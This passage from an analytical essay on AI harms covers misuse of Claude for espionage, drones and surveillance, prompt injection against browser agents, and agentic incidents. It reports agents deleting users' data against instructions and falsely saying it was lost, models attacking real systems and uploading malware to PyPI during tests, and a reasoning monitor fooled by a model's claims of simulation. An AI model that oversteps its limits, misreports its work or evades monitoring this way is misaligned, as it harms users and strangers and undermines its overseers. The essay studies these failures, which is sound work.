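A Russian-speaking espionage group has since achieved the same effect by other means. According to Anthropic, the group's AI agents monitored whether security products recognised its malware. If one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the program until the product no longer recognised it. Spies used to have to write a new tool each time security companies learned to detect an old one. Replacing a tool now takes them much less work.

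The example of autonomous weapons, which looked more far-fetched, also came true. Freelance programmers in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of armed drones. A small onboard model could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. The programmers tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and test-fired it. The test apparently failed, since the group asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong.

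**Surveillance.** Governments once needed many analysts to read what their citizens wrote. Weidinger and colleagues pointed out that a language model can learn to recognise a type of text from a few examples, and so could find political dissent in large volumes of text. An Iranian unit used Claude in almost exactly this way, to search hundreds of thousands of social media posts and select 39 opposition accounts to monitor. In China, an intelligence unit for religious affairs that once had many teams of analysts is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

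The forecast covered using AI to read what people write, but not to contact them afterwards. In another Chinese operation, someone who knew no Arabic used Claude to write to people in Syria in the regional dialect and translate their replies, in order to recruit informants on Uyghur military units.

### What researchers wrote about agents before 2022

The argument that early researchers missed harm by agents is based on how they defined safety. The Instigator, Yea-sayer and Impostor effects all concern what a chatbot says. An agent does most of its harm through its actions, which a test of what a system says may not detect.

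Such a test gives each reply a score $s(x, y)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ is the reply. When the reply is a command, its harm is better written as $h(y, e)$, where $e$ is the state of the system that runs it. A command to delete a table of records is routine if the table is a practice copy, and disastrous if it holds a hospital's only patient files. If the input doesn't show which table it is, $s$ is the same in both cases but $h$ is very different. A more accurate classifier would not help, because the text doesn't contain the missing information.

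The chatbot researchers knew that harm depends on more than words, since they had considered who might be listening. They could have extended this idea to machines that act on a chatbot's output. But their chatbots were not connected to such machines, so the researchers had little reason to test for this kind of harm.

Much earlier, researchers in AI alignment had begun to think about machines that act. In March 2021, Kenton and colleagues observed that most alignment work assumed a delegate agent, which acts in the world on a person's behalf. A typical example was a cleaning robot. They instead studied language agents, which can only produce text. These had received less attention, perhaps because people thought text alone could do little serious harm. Kenton and colleagues disputed that view, and most of their paper deals with harms such as deception and manipulation. They left malicious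 use to others.

"Alignment of Language Agents" acknowledged that the distinction between language agents and delegate agents was fuzzy, since somebody could connect a language agent's output to a physical device. The distinction has turned out to be even fuzzier, because computers accept many commands as text. A model with access to a command line can delete files or move money without any physical device, and the agents of 2026 do the work of delegate agents by producing text.

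Kenton and colleagues considered that a language agent might gain the ability to act by manipulating a human gatekeeper into giving it unrestricted internet access. Developers of assistants instead gave their models browsers and command lines voluntarily, because customers wanted the work done.

Nakano and colleagues could give a more concrete example because they had already connected a model, WebGPT, to the web. They wrote that if WebGPT had been able to fill in forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for one of its answers. The model could have tried this by chance during training, even if no human had demonstrated it, and if doing so had earned a higher reward, reinforcement learning would probably have made it more common.

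"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" judged the risk of giving its model web access to be very low. The model could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links, and it seemed far from able to get around those limits. But the paper argued that developers should have to meet a higher burden of proof before giving more capable models access to the web, "even at train time". It also suggested tripwire tests to catch a model early if it exploits such access.

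The OpenAI team's discussion is three paragraphs long and reports no test, but it explains how the harm could arise and gives developers a rule for deciding on access. Dialogue safety research did not cover agentic harm, but the team had described it almost a year before ChatGPT.

### Attacks by agents on a person's orders

A person who directs an agent can do far more damage than one who copies text from a chatbot, because the agent also does the work. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described hackers who had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to carry out cyberattacks. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, that the hackers targeted about 30 organisations, and that Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.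 Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) adds that the hackers got into only a small number of the targets.

The hackers told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security company, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Checking one task at a time would have found little wrong, and the automatic chatbot tests of 2021 had the same weakness. Hallucination protected some of the victims, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work and the hackers had to check its results.

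Within a year, this method had spread from spies to ordinary criminals, partly because anyone can download software that organises such attacks. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, attackers used a single stolen token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

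People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the stolen data. None of the operations depended on a wholly new technique, and in several of the most serious ones a person directed every step. More autonomy therefore doesn't always make a given attack more harmful. It mostly lets one person attack more victims at once, including small ones that weren't worth the effort before.

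British officials describe the same pattern. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without changing their goals much. On November 24, 2026, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its explanation that attackers combine agent software, originally built to test a client's defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency added that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new.

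"A marked rise" does not specify the size of the increase. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that three weeks earlier, the agency's experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Both statements can be true if attackers are mostly using agents to exploit old, unfixed flaws.

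### Agents that destroyed their users' data

An agent can cause harm that nobody intended. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told it not to change anything without his permission. The agent also told him that he could not get the data back, but he was able to recover it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to keep test databases separate from live ones. In the notation above, Replit changed $e$ so that the same mistake would do less damage.

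In the same month, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, lost a user's files. According to the user, it tried to create a folder, did not detect that the attempt had failed, and then moved the files one by one to the missing folder. On Windows, this renames a file instead of moving it, so each file replaced the one before.

The false statement about Lemkin's backup is an ordinary hallucination that earlier researchers would have recognised. The deletions fit none of the three effects that Dinan and colleagues named. The agents wrote nothing abusive, and neither user had asked for advice.

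### Instructions hidden in web pages

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model will read, such as a web page or an email. It works because the model receives the user's request and the page's content as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. For example, a user might ask an agent to compare hotels, and a review on one hotel's page might include an instruction to send the user's password to a stranger. An agent logged in to the user's accounts could carry out that instruction, whereas a chatbot could only give an odd reply.

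Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025), in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, demonstrated such attacks on Browser Use, a popular open-source agent. They used web content to make the agent give away login details, and they found a way around its check on which sites it may visit.

Browser Use can keep passwords from the model by giving it a placeholder, which the software replaces with the real password when it carries out an action. This also keeps the password from the company that runs the model. The feature alone does not prevent theft, because if a hostile page gets the agent to type the placeholder into the attacker's form, the software may fill in the real password there.

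Mudryi and colleagues recommend separating the part of the agent that plans from the part that carries out the plan. If the planner never reads untrusted pages, an instruction hidden in one is less likely to change the agent's goal. The separation makes the agent less flexible, since many tasks depend on reacting to what a page contains.

*Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research on ten threats to agents and six features of their design, including memory, tool use and input from several sources. Prompt injection, which the survey treats as a form of goal hijacking, was the only threat that researchers had linked to all six features.

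A small failure rate can still add up. Suppose that a share $q$ of pages contains a hidden instruction and that a share $s$ of those instructions work. An agent that reads $n$ pages then falls for at least one with probability

$$1-(1-qs)^n.$$

If one page in 10,000 contains an attack and one attack in ten succeeds, an agent that reads 1,000 pages has about a 1% chance of following an attacker's instructions. Among ten million such agents, about 100,000 would do so.

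In a prompt injection, someone other than the user intends the harm, so the attack falls between a directed attack and unrequested harm. Dialogue safety researchers mostly studied two-party conversations, in which any attacker was the user. The closest example of a third party in their literature was the group of users who corrupted Tay, but they had to change what it learned, whereas prompt injection changes only the model's input.

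### Models that attacked real systems during tests

The hardest cases to classify come from tests in which a model was asked to attack one target but attacked another. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which the company's models broke into real systems. Each occurred during a capture-the-flag exercise, where a model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions did not state which systems the exercise covered. They said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the public versions' safeguards against cyberattacks.

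| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs, then used login details from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly described them as a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but took it to be part of the exercise |
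| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | Decided that it was on a copy of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet examined in depth |

One can reasonably argue that these were directed attacks. The testers had ordered a break-in, and the models never pursued any other goal, even though they were sent to the wrong target. When Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in July, it thought they were closer to operational failures.

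Nobody had ordered the models to attack a security company or users of PyPI, and they should have stopped when they saw evidence that the targets were real. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault. It identified biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, in which they kept working on the task even when this could cause harm.

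One way to separate the two readings is to ask whether the model would have stopped if it had known the fact that made its action harmful. Anthropic tested this by restarting the models from points in the original records, changing the evidence they saw and observing what they did next.

Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its case is therefore close to a misdirected order, although it almost never checked whether the company was a permitted target. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more readily as the evidence of a real target grew stronger, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous, and only then did it stand down. Its attack is therefore much closer to unrequested harm. The research model had stopped by itself, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck. Two incidents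 with nearly the same instructions can belong in different categories, and a record of what the model did is not enough to decide which.

The attack by Mythos 5 also resembles the Wikipedia example of 2021. In both, a model puts something false or harmful into a public resource that strangers trust, because doing so helps with its task. Nakano and colleagues were also right that the danger could arise before a model's release. Their rule about access would not have been enough, because Anthropic had not meant to give these models any access.

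Other incidents involved no such error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions in that test as well. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in July. Across these incidents, models got onto the internet through an error, with permission or by breaking out, and none is reported to have persuaded a gatekeeper to grant access.

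Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious. It also simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet. Anthropic has a stake in these conclusions, and it has given the outside evaluator METR access to the records for an independent investigation.

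The company also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the original attacks. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught such behaviour. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5 because it also treated the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated as true. Five years after Dinan and colleagues published their tests, a safety check could still fail because it relied on what an agent wrote.

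## Why some harms were missed

Chatbot researchers before 2022 barely mentioned sycophancy, harm by agents or delusions, and gave emotional dependence only a short passage. There are at least seven plausible explanations. If one of them is right, researchers should have missed some kinds of harm and noticed others:

| Possible explanation | What researchers should have missed |
|---|---|
| Their chatbots had no tools or tasks | Harmful actions |
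| Their chatbots learned by imitation, not from approval | Flattery |
| Their tests used single replies or short conversations | Harms that build up over weeks |
| They pictured a small release | Harms that affect few users |
| Tay was their model of failure | Polite, private harms that users welcome |
| Knowledge was split between fields | Harms that other fields had described |
| They excluded some harms on purpose | Harms on their lists of exclusions |

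With so few missed harms to explain, nearly every explanation fits some of them. The cases that an explanation gets wrong are more informative.

### Chatbots without tools or ratings

BlenderBot could not delete a file or send an email, and its makers did not test for harmful actions. Nakano and colleagues, who gave their model a browser, discussed what it might do with more access. This contrast supports the first explanation. But Kenton and colleagues discussed the same danger without building such a system, and commercial voice assistants already had tools. In January 2017, a television presenter in San Diego repeated a story about a girl who had ordered a dollhouse through Amazon's Alexa. Viewers reported that their own devices then tried to order one. A stranger's words had triggered an action the owner didn't request, much as hidden text on a web page can with AI assistants today.

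Dinan and colleagues even had an example of a system with a tool, but they classified the case as unsafe advice. Siri had set an alarm for the user who was taking opioids, and the user misunderstood this action. The lack of tools therefore explains why chatbot researchers ran no experiments on harmful actions, but it doesn't fully explain why they had no category for them.

WebGPT is also the natural comparison for the second explanation, because Nakano and colleagues trained it both to imitate people and to win their approval. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. A model that only imitated the demonstrators would probably not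 get above 50%, so the gain probably came from choosing answers for approval.

Choosing the answers that raters prefer can also reward faults they don't notice. The WebGPT team did not measure hallucination directly because raters found subtle cases hard to spot. The team also warned that citations made the answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on them too much. It reported that its model tended to accept the assumptions in a question, in the same year that Dinan and colleagues described a flattering companion as a hypothetical case.

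Other differences between WebGPT and BlenderBot complicate the comparison. WebGPT was far larger, and it answered factual questions, which contain more assumptions that a model can accept than small talk does. Cotra described sycophancy without training any model, and a suitable test might have found some even in BlenderBot. Working with human approval probably gave the WebGPT team a reason to look for sycophancy.

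### Short tests and small releases

Testing replies one at a time can miss a harm that grows slightly with each reply. Suppose each agreeable reply raises the odds a user gives to a false belief by 2%. After 200 replies, the odds are $1.02^{200} \approx 52$ times as high, which turns odds of 1 to 50 into roughly even odds. Real people don't change their minds so regularly, but the example shows how a conversation can be harmful even if each reply looks acceptable.

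This explanation fits dependence and delusion well. Ghosh and colleagues add that people soon noticed how brittle earlier chatbots were, whereas today they can start with homework help and gradually begin confiding their distress. But Replika users had become attached to their companions by 2021, so a chatbot's brittleness did not always prevent dependence.

Dinan and colleagues also knew that some risks become clearer over time. They called for, but did not build, a benchmark (a standard test) for detecting intentions of self-harm "over the course of human-bot conversations", and cited evidence that a person's earlier posts help to identify a risk of suicide. However, short tests are a poor explanation for why researchers missed sycophancy, because a tester can find it by asking a question and then objecting to the answer.

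The size of the expected release also mattered. In 2021, Dinan and colleagues proposed a framework to help researchers decide whether and how to release a chatbot. It has eight parts:

1. **Intended use:** state what the model is for, and consider what else people might do with it.
2. **Audience:** work out who will use it, including people outside the intended group.
3. **Envisioning impact:** imagine the possible benefits and harms.
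4. **Investigating impact:** test for them.
5. **Wider viewpoints:** consult outside experts and the communities affected.
6. **Policies:** set rules that encourage good uses and limit harmful ones.
7. **Transparency:** give people the information they need to decide whether to use the model.
8. **Feedback:** let users report problems, and improve the model in response.

"Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI" (2021) applies its framework for release decisions to two imaginary cases. In the first, researchers publish a model of several billion parameters so that other academics can build on it. In the second, the same researchers also offer a small demonstration on a website. The suggested safeguards suit releases of this size. They include a restrictive licence, access on request and a web page for reporting faults for the published model, and a password and a limit on the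 number of users for the demonstration. The framework was not meant to block useful research "except in extreme circumstances".

Neither case is a product for the general public, although Dinan and colleagues wrote that an audience might number in the millions and that somebody might build a product from a published model. A small demonstration would reveal little about rare harms. If its users resembled ChatGPT's, 0.15% of them would show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The chance that 180 users would include even one such person would be

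$$1-(1-0.0015)^{180} \approx 24\%.$$

The researchers would probably never meet the people most at risk. Google cited safety as one reason for not offering a public demonstration of Meena. This caution also meant that Google could not learn from public use.

Flattery is common enough to appear in a small trial, so the fact that researchers expected a small release doesn't explain why they missed it. They could also have imagined a mass audience, since Microsoft had reported 660 million users for XiaoIce.

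### Tay and the tools at hand

Tay failed in public, after a deliberate attack, in language that anyone could recognise as offensive. Researchers who expected the next failure to look similar would pay little attention to a chatbot that was kind to a lonely person in private. Dinan and colleagues named their first effect after Tay and based one of their test settings on an analysis of Tay that argued designers must expect attacks.

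The Yea-sayer and Impostor effects came from failures other than Tay. The first recalls ELIZA, and the main example of the second involves Siri. Tay seems to have influenced the experiments more than the categories. Dinan and colleagues offered automatic and human tests for offensive replies, but no test for the Impostor effect.

The researchers may have tested only what they had tools for. They built their tests from existing software and knew of no open-source tool for detecting medical questions, suicidal users or emergencies in conversations with chatbots. This explanation is hard to distinguish from the one about Tay, because both would have led to a focus on offensive language.

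Dinan and colleagues left privacy outside the scope of their paper, even though the Korean chatbot Luda had gone offline after a prominent privacy failure six months before the paper appeared. This is only one case, but it suggests that the available tools influenced what researchers studied at least as much as the memory of a scandal did.

Dinan and colleagues cited psychological research showing that people respond more strongly to a vivid story than to large numbers. They urged practitioners to watch for such biases in themselves.

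### Separate fields and deliberate exclusions

Doctors had tested voice assistants on suicidal statements, psychologists had interviewed Replika users, and alignment researchers had described sycophancy. Chatbot researchers may seldom have read this work, and so missed harms that others already understood.

Some evidence suggests that their wider field, natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language), is isolated from other disciplines. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) analysed 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 of the field's papers. Computer science received 81.8% of the citations, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8%, psychology 2.6% and sociology 1.0%. Psychology's share was five percentage points below the average across all the fields they studied.

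They summarised the spread of citations in an index of diversity:

$$1-\sum_f p_f^2,$$

where $p_f$ is the share of citations that go to field $f$. The index is 0 if all citations go to one field, and approaches 1 if they are spread evenly over many. The five shares above give about 0.32. The index was 0.58 in 1980 and had fallen to 0.31 by 2022, the lowest value in the data. Wahle and colleagues also cite a survey in which most researchers in the field thought it should use more insights from other disciplines, but also believed that their colleagues did not care about this.

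These figures cover the whole field, and chatbot safety is a tiny part of it. They also don't measure how separate chatbot research was from either human-computer interaction or AI alignment, because the classification largely counts all three as computer science. The papers themselves are better evidence. When Dinan and colleagues discuss why chatbots misbehave, they cite research on training data, modelling and evaluation, but none on AI alignment. However, they took their Siri example from a medical study and drew heavily on the psychology of risk.

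Researchers could miss a warning even when they drew on several fields. Weidinger and colleagues, a team of 23, drew on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, race and gender studies, and news reports. One of them, Zac Kenton, had led the work on language agents. Yet they did not include sycophancy among their 21 risks. Timing was part of the problem, because they finished their work before Cotra's article appeared.

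The division between fields explains why developers were slow to act on suicidal users and dependence, but not why delusions were recognized late. Østergaard made the first clear forecast of delusions only in 2023, and before then there seems to have been no warning for one field to pass on to another.

Researchers left out some other harms on purpose. Dinan and colleagues set aside privacy and human-like relationships. Weidinger and colleagues left out faked video and abilities that they thought were several years away. Kenton and colleagues left malicious use to others. But researchers can exclude a harm on purpose only if they have thought of it, and neither Dinan's exclusions nor Weidinger's include sycophancy or delusion.

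### Collingridge's dilemma

All seven explanations concern the choices of a particular group. Another possibility is that nobody could have done much better so early. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its effects to justify changing it. Once the effects are clear, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

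People working on AI ethics already knew of this dilemma. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) connected it to how hard it is for developers to identify the harms of their own systems before release. Language models make the first half of the dilemma worse because even their makers do not know what a new model can do, so researchers could hardly have listed every harm that its undiscovered abilities might cause. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), Sam Bowman described the industry's record of recognising a model's abilities before release as "spotty".

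Some harms were much harder to foresee than others. In 2021, it was hard to know what effect long conversations with a fluent model would have on someone prone to psychosis. But researchers could easily have foreseen that suicidal people would talk to chatbots, because published studies had already tested how voice assistants answered them.

The second half of Collingridge's dilemma fits assistants only partly. Collingridge called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". This can be low for an assistant, since OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering update within three days. But it rises as people come to depend on a model, and many users grieved when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. It also rises as an industry commits to one technology. Ghosh and colleagues argue that alternatives become harder to reach as money and talent concentrate on chatbots. Competition can make this worse.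 According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought rivals may put all their effort into improving the same kind of technology and stop exploring others.

Collingridge did not consider the dilemma hopeless, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes in applying it to AI. He recommended making decisions that are easy to reverse, keeping a range of options so that nobody relies on just one, and monitoring a technology even after it is established, none of which depends on better predictions. For an assistant, this could mean trying a new personality on a small share of users while keeping the old version available. It would also mean delaying features that encourage attachment until the company can measure dependence, because dependence is harder to reverse than a software update.

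### Were enough warnings already available?

A rival view is that companies are mostly to blame because they did not use the existing research. By 2021, somebody had written down most of the harms that later appeared. Companies then released assistants without testing for several of them, although anyone who had read the research could have written the tests.

The history of testing how chatbots respond to people in crisis supports this view. In July 2021, Dinan and colleagues asked for benchmarks covering requests for medical advice, intentions of self-harm, and emergencies such as fires. They suggested that a chatbot could respond in these cases with a message prepared by experts. OpenAI did not include sycophancy in its required tests, which is an even clearer example of a developer failing to act on research.

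Model documentation gives broader evidence. Rao and colleagues compared model cards on Hugging Face from before October 2022 with those available in July 2024:

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | 32,111 | 461,181 |
| Cards with a section on risks | 17% | 14% |
| Cards with a risk section not copied from another card | 322 | 2,672 |
| Average length of those sections, in characters | 883 | 760 |

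The share of distinct risks that concerned misinformation fell to about a third of its earlier level, even though ChatGPT had made hallucination widely known in the meantime. The share concerning malicious use rose fourfold, but only to 4%. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are adapted from older ones and reuse their documentation. Most of the developers don't run a public assistant, so the figures are better evidence of developers' general habits than of what OpenAI or Google knew.

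Companies had taken up the warnings about offensive language and also tested for several kinds of misuse. OpenAI's March 2023 report on the risks of GPT-4 describes tests by more than 50 outside experts and includes a section on overreliance. Companies were slower to address harms that users did not complain about.

Some harms did not appear in anything published by 2021, so even a company that had read all of it would have been surprised by them. They include grief over a withdrawn AI companion and the flood of machine-written stories sent to magazines. The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release.

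Warnings can also be of little use if developers don't know which ones matter most. Testing each of the 967 risks in the MIT repository for a week would take one person more than 18 years. The experiments of 2019 to 2021 pointed mainly to offensive language.

The uptake argument is therefore strongest where research had already produced a usable test, as it had for sycophancy by 2025. Researchers share the responsibility where they had written only a short passage, as they had about dependence on companion chatbots. They could have developed the idea further, though a company with far more money and users could have too.

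Dinan and colleagues would probably object to being judged by how complete their list was. They wanted to base safety on resilience rather than on the absence of risk. By resilience they meant the ability of users, developers and technology together to anticipate new threats and changes in values. They acknowledged that their tests could reveal particular errors but could not prove that a system had none. Like Collingridge, they favoured systems that people could adapt quickly.

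Resilience is a reasonable aim, but it has to work for harms that nobody predicted. The framework relies partly on user feedback, which works well for insulting replies, because users have every reason to complain, but badly for flattery. In the GPT-4o update, user feedback contributed to the flattery, although public complaints then helped to expose and correct it. Someone with a delusion is even less likely than a flattered user to report a chatbot that agrees with them. For such harms, developers need reports from relatives, clinicians and independent testers. The framework recommends consulting outsiders, but its examples of feedback all come from people who use the model.

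### Can structured exercises improve foresight?

If the problem was partly a lack of imagination, a better method of imagining harms might have helped. Dinan and colleagues suggested reviewing the effects of similar research and asking how a science fiction author would turn the project into a dystopia. They compared this step to a 2020 rule at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work. NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist the following year.

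Consulting more people should help, provided that they don't all think alike. If each of $k$ people has an independent chance $p$ of naming a given harm, the chance that at least one of them names it is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each person has a 10% chance of naming a particular harm, at least one of ten people working independently will name it about 65% of the time. But if all ten work in the same laboratory and read the same papers, their chances are not independent, and the group may do little better than one person. So a psychiatrist would probably have added more to a chatbot team in 2021 than another expert on offensive language.

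Newer software tools are meant to provide this variety. Rao and colleagues describe several, including AHA!, which presents short stories about a system's failures and collects examples of harm from crowdworkers and language models. Its developers reported in 2023 that the two sources together produced more varied examples than either alone. Another tool, Farsight, shows developers news stories about related incidents while they build a prototype. In a 2024 study with 42 people who built such prototypes, those who used Farsight became better at identifying harms without help.

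*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) tested how well language models can anticipate the harms of AI. General instruction-following models left gaps in some categories of harm, compared with models trained on harms described in the news. The study treats such tools as a support for human judgement, not a substitute. But the news available for training a model in 2021 would have included many reports about Tay and few about people becoming dependent on companion chatbots.

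These studies show that structured exercises help people name more harms, or more varied ones, but not that the added harms later occur. Testing that would require recording the predictions and checking them against events several years later. The evidence therefore supports using such exercises, but it doesn't establish that one run in 2021 would have identified sycophancy or delusion.

### Taxonomies since 2022

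Later taxonomies have relied more on recorded harm and less on forecasts. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) drew on a collection of more than 1,500 incidents and issues. It covers AI and automation of every kind and divides harms into nine types with 69 subcategories. Gavin Abercrombie also co-wrote the 2021 paper that named the three effects.

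The taxonomy was also built differently. More than 25 volunteers from various professions and countries answered an open call and met at least every two weeks. They repeatedly applied the draft to real incidents, compared their labels and revised the definitions they disagreed on. Outside experts also commented on the draft. The final version lists psychological harm as a separate type, which makes it easier to classify a user's distress even when no reply was offensive.

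Other revisions added subjects that earlier authors had excluded. Weidinger and colleagues had left out the working conditions of people who label data. *The Only Way is Ethics* (2024) describes a taxonomy by Irene Solaiman and colleagues whose seven categories of harm include the labour behind data and content moderation. A separate set of categories covers effects on society, such as the concentration of authority.

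DeepMind's taxonomy also changed. The 2021 version had an area for human-computer interaction, whereas a later version described by Rao and colleagues has one for human autonomy and integrity. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues also distinguished three layers at which harm can arise: the system's abilities, people's interaction with it, and its wider effects on society. According to an analysis of the AI Incident Database cited by Rao and colleagues, most incidents arose in people's interaction with the system. The automatic tests of 2021 examined only the system's abilities, because no person took part in the conversation.

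Basing a taxonomy on incidents corrects some old omissions but makes it less useful for forecasting. Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately limited theirs to documented and near-term harms, and they criticise existing taxonomies for going out of date quickly. They quote the United Nations' advisory body on AI, which called trying to write a complete list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand". They therefore designed their taxonomy so that others can extend it as new harms appear.
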